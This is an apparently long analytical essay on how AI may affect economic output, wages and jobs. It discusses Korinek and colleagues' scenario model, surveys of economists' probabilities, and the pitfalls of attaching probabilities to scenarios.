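The Riemann proof, which came six weeks after Epoch AI's report, makes it hard to defend the general claim that AI can't invent methods. Narayanan had said in July that language models seemed nowhere close to finding surprising connections between distant fields. According to Neuroskeptic, experts call the proof brilliantly creative and say it combines a huge range of mathematical ideas in unexpected ways. It isn't clear how to divide the credit between Alpöge and Claude, but Neuroskeptic has seen nobody suggest that Alpöge would have found the proof alone.

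The difference probably comes from how easily a model's errors can be detected. Lean rejects a false step at once, while testing a training method costs money and can give an ambiguous result. Williams thinks it equally possible that the skill behind the proof will soon speed up AI research, which also involves a lot of mathematical optimization, or that it won't extend far beyond mathematics and code.

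### Who would have the jobs

The optimistic answer is that AI's discoveries could create work, as new goods did after 1940. People had to design, make, sell and repair those goods, which created new occupations, and most of the workforce ended up in jobs that nobody had planned. If AI makes ideas plentiful, the people who test them become more valuable, and the growing backlog in the scientists' survey suggests there is plenty for them to do. For example, a hospital that runs more drug trials needs more nurses to look after the patients.

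Narayanan expects effort to shift from building things to evaluating them. He compares this to shipping, where engines replaced rowers but modern ships have dozens of specialized jobs for people who decide where to go and how to get there. In science, he predicts new roles for people who turn AI's solutions into human understanding. Tao has likewise argued that mathematicians should put less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on explaining and refining proofs.

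Other evidence suggests that new capabilities may need very few people. OpenAI describes an experiment in which GPT-5 redesigned a standard procedure for copying DNA and made it 79 times more efficient. The model proposed each change, including a new combination of two enzymes, and learned from each round of results. The scientists only carried out its instructions and uploaded the data. In the laboratory with Ginkgo, robots also did much of the manual work.

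AI can also do some of the evaluating. Mathematicians usually take months to check a major proof, but software confirmed Alpöge's proof within a day. Dana Moshkovitz, who spent years trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, found OpenAI's paper so badly written that she needed an AI model to help her read it. If Korinek and Suh are right that new jobs only recombine old tasks, machines may take those jobs too. The record since 1940 doesn't rule this out, because earlier machines could rarely learn new work as soon as it appeared.

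For the next decade, the optimists have the better argument about testing. Work with robots and a glowing protein is far simpler than a clinical trial, in which people have to recruit, examine and follow thousands of patients for years. The argument is weaker for jobs in mathematics and software, where machines can already check much of the work.

New products also differ in how many people they take to supply. A billion dollars spent on home care pays for 20,000 carers at $50,000 each. A new pill with the same sales might need a few hundred people to make it, and if it prevents a disease, fewer people are needed to treat that disease. The pill's inventors, patients and shareholders would have more to spend on other things, including home care, but that spending would employ people in old kinds of work. Trials of the drug could employ thousands of people over ten years, but very few would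 be needed once it is on sale.

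## Turning a scenario into numbers for output, wages and jobs

A finance ministry that wants to forecast its income tax revenue for 2030 needs figures for output, wages and unemployment, and a way to see how they change if AI does more or less than expected. Examples like the pill and the home carers can't provide these, but Korinek and colleagues built a model of the American economy that does. They publish every assumption behind their modest, substantial and extreme cases, so anyone who disagrees with an assumption can change it and work out the new results.

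### Six inputs

The model sorts workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office work, employ 62.4 percent of American workers. The other group is everyone else, from builders to cooks. In the model, AI can do tasks only in the cognitive group.

Three inputs describe how much AI does:

- Tasks affected is the share of the economy's tasks that AI can help with or do, where each task counts in proportion to the wages that employers paid for it before AI.
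- Diffusion is how often people actually use AI for those tasks. If AI can review contracts but law firms use it for only four contracts in ten, diffusion is 40 percent.
- Gain per task is how much cheaper AI makes each of those reviews. The paper measures it in natural logarithms, so a gain of 0.45 means that the cost falls to 64 percent of what it was (e^−0.45 = 0.64), or that productivity rises by 57 percent.

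The other three describe what happens to workers:

- The automation share is the part of AI's work that it does alone.
- The reinstatement ratio is the number of new tasks for people created for each task automated.
- Ease of changing occupation compares a cognitive worker's job search outside the cognitive group with the same search inside it. A value of 1 would mean that the two work equally well. The normal value is 0.17, which fits the fact that about one in seven people who find a job switch groups.

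All three cases start from the same estimates for mid-2026. Records of how people use Claude at work suggest that AI affects 14 percent of tasks, and Census Bureau surveys of firms suggest a diffusion of about 10 percent. Together, these imply that AI was doing about 1.4 percent of the economy's work. The values for 2030 are assumptions, some loosely tied to evidence. For example, the automation share in the modest case is based on conversations on Claude's website, where people hand over the whole task about half the time.

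In the table, the first six rows are inputs and the rest are results.

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected | | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion | | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task (logarithm) | | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share | | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Reinstatement ratio | | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ease of changing occupation | | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
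| GDP, compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wage, compared with no AI | | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | 0% | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
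| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

### One formula, a tenfold disagreement

Multiplying the share of tasks affected by the diffusion rate gives the share of the economy's work that AI does: 4 percent in the modest case, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one. Multiplying that share by the gain per task gives an average saving of 1.2, 5.4 and 24 percent across all the work that people did before AI.

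Wages make up 60 percent of the economy's costs, so multiplying these savings by 0.6 gives the approximate rise in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labor and capital used to produce it. The results are about 0.7, 3.2 and 14.4 percent, while the exact model gives 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 percent. The automation share does not affect this step, because a cheaper contract review saves the same amount whether a lawyer or a machine does it.

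Daron Acemoglu had used nearly the same formula in 2024. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) used his formula with inputs based on their own reading of the evidence and got a result ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists both sets of inputs.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
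| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labor share, adjusted for exposure to AI | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 10 |

No input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences are all in the same direction and their effects multiply together. Combining Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent with Acemoglu's other numbers would give a gain of 2 percent.

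Acemoglu's 23 percent will probably go out of date before the other inputs. According to MIT Sloan, he thought AI could profitably do only about a quarter of the tasks it could affect, because using it for the rest might cost more than it saved. That share rises whenever AI gets cheaper or easier to install, just as the small insurer switches to AI once the setup cost halves.

The modest case has almost the same inputs as Acemoglu's forecast and reaches almost the same total, but by 2030 instead of after ten years. Acemoglu's inputs imply that AI will eventually do 4.6 percent of the economy's work, and Aghion and Bunel's imply 30 percent. The evidence so far can't show which is right, because an estimate of 1.4 percent for mid-2026 is compatible with either.

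### From productivity to output

GDP rises by more than twice as much as productivity in each of the three cases, mainly because the economy also acquires more capital. When AI takes over a task, the money that used to pay a worker goes to computers, software and data centers. Higher demand for these raises the return on owning them, which attracts investors. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent increase in what capital earns.

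In the substantial case, the economy has 13.8 percent more capital than it would without AI. Capital earns roughly 42 percent of income, so the extra capital adds about 5.4 percent to output. Higher productivity adds 3 percent, and higher unemployment subtracts about half a percent. The total is roughly 8 percent, close to the published 8.3. In the extreme case, the capital stock is 56 percent larger, which adds more to GDP than higher productivity does.

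It isn't obvious where so much capital would come from. The economy in the model has capital worth about three and a half years of output, so a 56 percent increase equals almost two years of output. Investors would have to supply nearly all of it between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, or more than half of GDP each year on top of normal investment. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that past saving rates would imply a smaller response. They chose a larger one because AI mostly needs computing equipment, which companies can finance around the world and build in a year or two.

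If capital grows by only 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in its earnings, the GDP gain in the extreme case drops from 32 percent to 21 percent. The average wage is then 9 percent lower than it would be without AI, instead of 10 percent higher. In the substantial case it is 1.6 percent lower. Whether AI raises the average wage by 2030 therefore depends heavily on how quickly people can build data centers, as well as on what AI can do.

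### How workers fare

Builders and cooks earn more in the model even though AI doesn't help them with their work. As the economy gets richer, people want more buildings and restaurant meals. Each one still takes as much labor as before, so employers have to attract workers from the cognitive group. In the extreme case, employers pay builders and cooks 34 percent more than they would without AI.

Two things slow this movement. Pay in cognitive jobs closes only half the gap to its new level each year, so employers lay people off instead of keeping them at much lower wages. Those workers then struggle to find work in the other group. Managers and professionals may struggle most, since in normal times only 10 percent of those who find a job after unemployment leave cognitive work, compared with 28 percent of sales and office workers. In the extreme case, 17.9 percent of cognitive workers are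 unemployed in 2030.

That figure depends on how quickly pay is assumed to adjust. If pay adjusted immediately, unemployment among cognitive workers would be only 2.6 percent, but their wages would be 42 percent lower than without AI. If pay barely adjusted, their wages would be almost 3 percent higher than without AI, but their unemployment would reach 24 percent. The model gives a better estimate of how much cognitive workers lose than of whether the loss comes through lower pay or unemployment.

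Workers' total income barely changes even in the extreme case, because other workers gain about as much as cognitive workers lose. Nearly all of the extra output goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher.

### Where the three scenarios fit

In the extreme case, which describes replacement, AI does 90 percent of its work without a worker, and no new tasks replace the ones people lose. A low automation share describes amplification, because most people who use AI keep doing the task themselves.

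Even with amplification, the share of people in cognitive occupations falls in the model, whatever values the other inputs take. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is set at 0.5, so when AI makes a task 10 percent cheaper, demand for it rises by only about 5 percent, and the employer needs roughly 5 percent less labor for it. This assumption rules out the growth in cognitive occupations, relative to the rest of the economy, that people who expect amplification hope for. According to Anthropic, some economists who read a draft questioned whether occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

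New capabilities fit the model least well. A planner could represent them with a very large gain per task, but that gain only makes existing work cheaper, while a cure for an untreatable disease is a new kind of good. The reinstatement ratio doesn't help much either, because it represents new tasks for people and a shift of income from capital back to workers, not new kinds of goods.

The innovation channel comes closest. In the model, research receives the same share of GDP with or without AI, so an economy that is a third larger spends a third more on research. In the extreme case, this raises annual growth in the stock of ideas from 1.67 percent to 2.02 percent. By 2030 that stock is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI.

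The effect is so small for several reasons. A few years of slightly faster growth add little, and each discovery makes the next one harder to find. If the larger research budget became permanent, the stock of ideas would end up about 10 percent larger, but only after decades. Research also has to wait for physical work, such as running experiments.

The model also leaves out the possibility that discoveries make AI better at automation, which then speeds up further discoveries, so Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the innovation effect "likely a lower bound." Korinek warns that fully automated AI research could cause a growth explosion within three years (Cole 2026, *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*). The extreme case includes some of the benefits of self-improving AI, but only because its assumed gain per task is large. The small innovation effect is therefore weak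 evidence that new capabilities won't matter, but better evidence that they won't matter until after 2030 if research continues to work roughly as it does now.

### A fast future that amplifies

None of the three cases describes a future in which powerful AI spreads quickly but mostly helps people, although the model allows it.

Many Americans seem to expect something like it. In an August 2026 survey, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 adults when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a professional, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-worthy discovery. They also asked how much people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

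| Input for 2030 | Median answer | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected | 44% | Extreme |
| Diffusion | 40% | Substantial |
| Gain per task | 0.44 | Substantial |
| Automation share | 47% | Modest |
| Ease of changing occupation | 0.064 | Between substantial and extreme |

The median respondent expects AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030. When Korinek and colleagues ran each person's answers through the model, the median GDP gain was 8.6 percent, close to the substantial case. But the median cognitive wage was 0.6 percent higher than without AI, compared with 0.3 percent lower in the substantial case, and the labor share was 57.2 percent, compared with 56.1 percent.

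The high figure for tasks affected is probably due partly to how the survey asked the question. Based on the list of eight tasks, the median cognitive worker expects AI to be capable of 71 percent of knowledge work. When asked about their own jobs, the same workers gave a median of 27 percent of their hours. Using 27 percent for everyone would put tasks affected at about 17 percent, below even the modest case. People also disagreed widely about how much time AI would save on a task that suits it. About 30 percent expected it to save none, while 49 percent expected it to cut the time at least in half.

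The paper's equations can also describe a more extreme version of this future. The table below uses the same speed as the extreme case and changes only the automation share, from 90 percent to an invented 10 percent. It shows the economy after everyone who lost a job has found another, and it leaves out the small innovation effect.

| Compared with no AI | 90% automated | 10% automated |
|---|---|---|
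| GDP | +43% | +23% |
| Average wage | +6.5% | +18% |
| Labor share | 45% | 57% |
| Cognitive employment | −23% | −8% |

In the first column, GDP rises by 43 percent rather than 32 percent because nobody is still looking for work. In the second, there is less automation, so the economy needs less new capital and grows less, but wages rise almost three times as much. Most workers would prefer the second column, though a government that cared only about GDP would choose the first.

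Under the test for 2035, even the second column would count as replacement, because the payroll of cognitive occupations falls 19 percent behind that of other occupations. Most of the cognitive job losses come from the assumption that demand responds weakly to lower prices. If the elasticity of demand were 1 instead of 0.5, cognitive employment would fall by only about 2 percent and the result would count as amplification, unless new products supplied most of AI's value. To tell amplification from replacement, a planner therefore has to estimate both how demand responds to lower prices and how often AI works alone.

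Even AI that is less powerful and advances more slowly than in the extreme case can replace workers if automation saves little money on each task and new capital is scarce. In one variant, Korinek and colleagues combined AI progress from the substantial case with the extreme case's effects on workers and a limited supply of capital. GDP was 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but workers' total income fell by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP.

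### What the model leaves out

The model doesn't include robots. Korinek and colleagues stop in 2030 largely because they don't know how soon AI will start to do physical work, which would threaten the builders and cooks who gain most in the extreme case. They also assume that lost wages never reduce spending enough to cause further layoffs. On the other hand, they leave out the extra demand from building data centers.

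The two groups of workers are very broad. The cognitive group contains radiologists, schoolteachers, programmers and telemarketers, and the model assigns them all the same wage. Anthropic mentions nursing as a job that displaced programmers might move into, but registered nurses are in the cognitive group too. In the model, a displaced programmer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, whereas studies find that displaced workers usually take pay cuts of 10 to 20 percent. A hospital therefore can't use the 21.5 percent fall in cognitive employment as a forecast for its radiologists.

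Anthropic reports that some reviewers considered the extreme case a thought experiment, while others thought the modest case understated the effects already visible. Ben Moll, an economist who commented on the draft, has since co-written *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026). Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively and that standard growth theory allows the economy to do the same. But they think growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and that 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline.

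They recommend thinking about how rich a country will become before its growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, which already seems fast to most people. At the extreme case's final growth rate, an economy becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30.

Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires five things at once. Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on what machines produce, rather than shift their money to things that still need human workers or scarce materials. Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest enough to produce it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value. Finally, AI has to automate research so thoroughly that technology improves explosively.

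The extreme case reaches double-digit growth without meeting all five conditions. AI does no physical work in it, and faster research adds almost nothing to growth. Its 15 percent growth comes from a rapid shift to AI in cognitive work, a shift that can't continue once AI has taken over most of that work. Moll and Imas's conditions are therefore too strict for a short burst of growth, though more convincing for lasting growth. Their doubts about investment apply even to the burst, because the extreme case needs so much new capital within a few years.

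Moll has also bet on his view. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. Moll's side loses if inflation-adjusted US GDP per person grows by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. He would lose the bet by 2030 in the extreme case but not in the substantial case, where growth of 5.4 percent is only slightly above the range he considers reasonable.

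## Putting probabilities on the scenarios

In Moll's bet, MacAskill's side risks $60,000 to win $240,000. If both sides care only about the money, MacAskill's side should think the chance of 15 percent growth in some year before 2034 is above 20 percent, and Moll and Ho should think it is below. A hospital that decides how many radiologists to train is also betting on the future, though it rarely works out what odds it has accepted. Scenario planners have argued for half a century over whether organizations should assign probabilities to their scenarios.

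### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

*Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) traces the dispute to two companies that borrowed Herman Kahn's method around 1970. At General Electric, Ian Wilson's team wrote four futures for the American consumer market and gave each an intuitive probability. At Shell, Pierre Wack's team wrote two futures for the oil market without probabilities. Wilson later joined a consulting group that worked closely with Shell, and he stopped assigning probabilities too.

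Wack wanted scenarios to replace the financial forecasts that he thought had dulled executives' thinking, and a scenario with a probability would have looked like another forecast. A colleague remembered him calling probability analysis "an enemy to thinking". His successors added practical reasons. Managers tend to plan for the scenario they are told is most likely, although an unlikely one may be the most dangerous. Teams can usually agree that a story is plausible, but they rarely agree on how likely it is. A logical objection is that probabilities should add up to 100 percent only if the list of futures is complete, and no list can include futures that nobody has imagined.

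Millett, drawing on more than 100 scenario projects, replies that executives never treat scenarios equally anyway, but drift toward the ones that suit their company's prejudices and hopes. He argues that having to assign probabilities makes them consider futures that are likely but unwelcome, and that having to defend the numbers reveals their hidden assumptions.

Millett used cross-impact analysis for many of these projects. The team picks up to 24 factors, lists two to four possible outcomes for each and gives every outcome a starting probability. Experts then judge how much each outcome would raise or lower the chance of every other, and software uses their judgments to find combinations of outcomes that fit together. Millett earned his living this way, so he has a stake in the method, but he concedes that probabilities suit only organizations that have enough time and whose managers are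 comfortable with numbers.

Opponents of assigning probabilities recommend treating all scenarios as equally likely, but this also assigns probabilities, and does so poorly. With four scenarios, replacement gets 25 percent. If the planner splits amplification into one version with rising pay and one with falling pay, replacement drops to 20 percent, although nothing about AI has changed.

Millett's argument is stronger when someone must choose between actions that would succeed in different futures. Wack's approach seems better for getting managers to notice a future at all. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* argues that planners should stop treating the two approaches as rivals and combine them in more ways.

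Korinek and colleagues leave probabilities out of their model of the American economy because they want to let readers compare the consequences of different assumptions, which readers can do whatever odds they prefer. But in 2023 Korinek advised governments to have teams of experts regularly update the probabilities of their scenarios. The two positions are compatible because the people who build the scenarios need not be the ones who assign the probabilities.

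### What economists expect

The best attempt to collect such probabilities is the survey by Karger and colleagues, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The questions took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour. The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and about 1 in 40 ended up in the sample. Only two of the economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited, but reweighting their answers to correct for this changed little.

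On average, the economists gave slow AI progress by 2030 a probability of 38.6 percent, moderate progress 47.4 percent and rapid progress 14.0 percent. The other groups gave similar probabilities. For rapid progress, superforecasters gave 12.6 percent and the public 18.1 percent. Individual economists differed much more than the groups did. The middle half of their estimates for slow progress ranged from 17 to 60 percent.

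Each figure is the chance that a scenario will be the best overall match for AI's abilities in 2030, so a world with excellent software and clumsy robots still has to be assigned to one scenario. The rapid scenario includes robots that can work in any home or factory, which is a good reason for its low probability. The figures are also becoming outdated. Another panel, questioned in February 2026, already gave rapid progress a higher probability, and nobody on either panel had seen AI prove the Riemann hypothesis or rewrite Bun in 11 days. In software, AI has probably passed the slow scenario already. A planner who used 39 percent for slow progress today would need to expect weak performance in robotics and other physical work to lower AI's overall level.

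The economists also forecast what would happen at each speed of AI progress. The ranges in parentheses run from the median economist's 10th percentile to her 90th, so she sees an 80 percent chance that the result will fall inside. The survey collected ranges for the rapid-progress and overall forecasts, but not for slow or moderate progress.

| Median economist's forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
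|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% (1.2–5.5%) |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Labor share, 2050 | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Labor force participation, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% (45.5–61.0%) |

Labor force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, now about 62 percent. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* charts these forecasts under the heading "The Participation Cliff". That heading is strong, since participation falls to about 59 percent by 2050 even with slow AI progress, largely because the population is aging. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the decline in the rapid scenario to AI, or about 10 million jobs. The labor share in the table starts at 55.5 percent rather than the 60 percent in Korinek and colleagues' model because the two teams measure it differently.

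Even if AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist expects growth of 3.3 percent and an unemployment rate of 6 percent. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme case, where AI does no physical work, growth reaches 15 percent and unemployment 12 percent. The economists' written reasons explain part of the gap. They expect businesses to take decades to adopt the new technology, as they did with electricity, and shortages of chips and power, an aging population and trade wars to hold growth back. The researchers suggest that the survey's web pages may also have kept respondents' forecasts too close to past values by displaying historical data prominently.

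The probabilities and the growth forecasts are at least consistent with each other. Weighting growth of 2.0, 2.6 and 3.3 percent by probabilities of 38.6, 47.4 and 14.0 percent gives an average of 2.5 percent, which is what the median economist predicted when asked for a single overall figure.

### Why the speed of AI explains so little

Karger and colleagues also used the survey to examine where the uncertainty comes from. They pooled the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 and divided the variance of those forecasts (their average squared distance from the mean) into four parts.

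| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given speed of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Economists' disagreement about growth at a given speed | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the speed | 4.9% |
| Economists' disagreement about the speed | 0.3% |

Speed therefore accounts for about 5 percent of the spread. Nearly all of this share comes from individual economists' uncertainty about which speed will occur, although a summary of the study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* attributes it to disagreement about AI's capabilities. Disagreement between economists about speed makes up 0.3 percent of the spread, while disagreement about effects makes up 16 percent.

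A short calculation reproduces the 5 percent. The economists expect growth to be about 1 percentage point higher with rapid progress than without it, and they give rapid progress a 14 percent chance. The variance between the two cases is therefore 0.14 × 0.86 × 1², or about 0.12. The whole spread has a standard deviation of 1.49 points, so the total variance is about 2.2, and 0.12 is about 5 percent of that. The speed of AI progress explains so little of the spread because the economists think it would change growth by only a point, while growth could differ by several points for other reasons.

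This calculation combines slow and moderate progress because the survey did not collect ranges under each. Treating them separately, using the median forecasts, raises the share to 8 or 9 percent, which is still small.

If the economists knew that AI progress would not be rapid, the standard deviation of their growth forecasts would fall only from 1.49 to 1.36 points. If they knew that progress would be rapid, the standard deviation would rise to 1.98, because they are least sure of the consequences in that case. Predicting AI progress is therefore the smaller problem, and a planner would learn more by studying how firms adopt AI, how demand responds to lower prices and whether new tasks appear for people.

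The finding has limits. Two economists who both imagine "rapid" progress may be picturing very different AI systems, and the analysis would then treat a disagreement about AI as one about economics. Karger and colleagues think this happened only to a small extent, because the respondents' written reasons show that they read the scenarios similarly. The sample also included few people who expect the most extreme progress, so although the finding is good evidence about why economists disagree with one another, it is weaker evidence about why they disagree with the heads of AI companies.

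### Published probabilities compared

Several other organizations and economists have published probabilities, but they have not attached them to the same things.

| Who | Probabilities | What separates the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | Slow 39%, moderate 47%, rapid 14% | Speed of AI progress to 2030 |
| appliedAI Institute | Plateau 5%, continued pace 50%, accelerated 45% | Speed of AI progress over three years |
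| Korinek | No AGI, AGI within 20 years, AGI within five years: more than 10% each | Whether and how soon AI can do all human work |
| Lascelles | Minor technology 25%, major technology 45%, unprecedented disruptor 30% (dystopian 3%, utopian 3%, mixed 24%) | Size of the economic effect, then who gains from it |

The first three rows concern speed. *Preparing for the Age of AI*, from the German appliedAI Institute, separates its projections "solely by the speed of capability progress" and leaves the effects on workers to a later chapter. Its 45 percent for accelerated progress, its fastest projection, doesn't necessarily conflict with the economists' 14 percent for theirs. Accelerated progress requires only that AI's gains compound and that sudden jumps in its independence become plausible, while the economists' fastest scenario includes robots that outwork people. The report's 5 percent for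 a plateau is harder to reconcile with the economists' 39 percent for slow progress, since their slow scenario is also fairly close to what AI can already do.

Korinek's figures are minimums that add up to 30 percent. If his list is complete, the probability of any one of the three cases could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. His figures are a useful warning against ignoring any of the cases, but nobody can compute a weighted average from them.

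Only Lascelles says much about the kind of change AI would bring, and only in the branches of his last scenario. In the dystopian branch, companies replace so many workers that falling demand wipes out the gains from AI. In the utopian branch, wages rise, governments can afford to support displaced workers, and AI brings breakthroughs in medicine and energy. This branch combines new capabilities with a good deal of replacement. In the mixed branch, governments tax AI computing and use the money to retrain and partly compensate workers who lose their jobs. All three branches assume that AI raises annual productivity growth by 5 to 10 percentage points, compared with 0.5 to 2.5 points for a major technology.

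The probabilities in this tree multiply along each branch. AI has a 30 percent chance of proving an unprecedented disruptor, and if it does, the dystopia has a 10 percent chance of following, so the dystopia's overall probability is 0.30 × 0.10, or 3 percent. Lascelles admits that the dystopia feels more plausible than the utopia, but he gives it a low probability because he thinks governments would step in if the economy were heading that way, which leads to the mixed branch. The dystopian and mixed branches add up to 27 percent, so he is in effect giving governments a 24 in 27 chance of succeeding. That is optimistic, given that 46 percent of the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey opposed a tax on AI computing.

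Some of these forecasters also have a stake in the answer. RBC manages investments, and its clients are probably more comfortable holding shares if the most likely future is a "golden age of growth". The appliedAI Institute lists five areas where it will concentrate its work, and demand for that work is greater if decision-makers expect rapid change. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, but neither organization explains its numbers fully enough for an outsider to check them against the evidence.

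### From speed to kind

None of these sets includes a probability for replacement, amplification, new capabilities or little effect. A planner can estimate these probabilities by starting with the probability of each speed of AI progress and then judging how likely each outcome would be at that speed. The weights below are the economists' averages, rounded. The other decimals, invented for illustration, are the chances of each outcome in 2035 if AI has progressed at the given speed by 2030.

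| Speed (weight) | Little effect | Amplification | Replacement | New capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (0.39) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Moderate (0.47) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Rapid (0.14) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Weighted total | 27% | 42% | 21% | 10% |

Each row adds up to 1, because something has to happen at every speed. The total for replacement is

0.39 × 0.08 + 0.47 × 0.25 + 0.14 × 0.45 = 0.031 + 0.118 + 0.063 = 0.212

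or about 21 percent. More than half of it comes from moderate progress. Replacement is most likely if AI advances rapidly, but rapid progress is itself unlikely, so someone who thought of replacement only as the result of rapid progress would miss most of the risk.

The invented decimals affect the result more than the economists' weights do. Raising the weight on rapid progress from 7 to 20 percent, a range that covers about the middle half of the economists' answers, and adjusting the other two weights in proportion raises the probability of replacement from 19 to 23 percent. With the original weight of 14 percent, raising the chance of replacement under moderate progress from 0.10 to 0.45, instead of using 0.25, raises the probability of replacement from 14 to 31 percent if amplification makes up the difference. Someone who expects customers to buy far more when services get cheaper would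 choose 0.10, and someone who expects AI to take over new tasks as soon as they appear would choose 0.45.

Combining one source's probabilities with another's definitions can be just as misleading. If the planner replaced the economists' weights with the appliedAI Institute's 5, 50 and 45 percent, the probability of replacement would jump to 33 percent. But the 0.45 chance of replacement in the bottom row is conditional on machines surpassing people at most tasks, and accelerated progress need not go that far.

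The hospital group can replace its first guesses with the new totals. The average number of radiologists it needs rises from 100 to 101, and the chance that it will need far fewer falls from 25 to 21 percent. These changes are small, and the main benefit of the calculation is that a colleague who disagrees can point to the cell in the table that she would change.

### How the estimates go wrong

A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely to come true. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this error the conjunction fallacy. It breaks the rule that two things cannot happen together more often than either one happens.

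The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment on 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though the first group's question also covered a suspension without an invasion. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

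Stories about AI often depend on several steps all happening. In Lascelles' dystopia, companies replace much of their workforce, the workers cut their spending, the fall in demand outweighs the gains from AI, and governments fail to stop the spiral. If each of the four steps had an even chance of following from the ones before, the whole story would be about 6 percent likely. A reader who judged it as a single vivid picture could easily say 20 percent. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps reveals this overestimate, as long as the planner estimates them before deciding on a total.

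Splitting a possibility into parts also makes it seem more likely. *Support Theory* (1994) proposes that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves, so they can give the same event different probabilities depending on how it is described. Its experiments confirmed that people raise their estimate of a possibility when its parts are spelled out, and lower it when the alternatives are. People's probabilities add up to 100 percent when there are only two possibilities, but with more, the probabilities they give the parts tend to add up to more than the probability they give the whole.

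Suppose the hospital's planner had divided replacement into three stories: office layoffs, an end to hiring beginners, and driverless trucks. She might have given each 15 percent, for a total of 45, compared with the 25 percent she gave replacement as a single scenario. If the other three scenarios stayed the same, her probabilities would add up to 120 percent. Scaling them back to 100 wouldn't correct the mistake, because replacement would still get 37.5 percent. She would do better to estimate the four totals first and divide them afterward, or to describe all four scenarios in equal detail. In the theory's experiments, the effect was also weaker when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities, so it may help to ask in how many of 100 similar countries each outcome would occur.

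Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who co-wrote Karger and colleagues' survey, found the same problem in scenario exercises. In experiments from his book on political experts, summarized by Econlib (2006), he asked specialists and other experts to imagine a range of futures for Canada, which might have broken up, and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities added up to about 100 percent. Afterward, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 percent. The exercise also led them to raise their estimates for events that never happened.

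Tetlock's "foxes," open-minded experts who drew on many ideas, usually predicted better than his "hedgehogs," who were committed to one big theory. But in this exercise, the foxes who specialized in the subject did worst. They could think of a convincing path to almost any outcome, while the hedgehogs dismissed the odd outcomes.

The exercise stretched people's ideas of what was possible, as Wack wanted, but it made the probabilities that Millett would want to attach less reliable. Two examples don't prove that every scenario workshop has this effect, and neither concerned AI. Still, anyone who wants both stories and probabilities could write down the probabilities before the stories, then ask for a reason for any that change.

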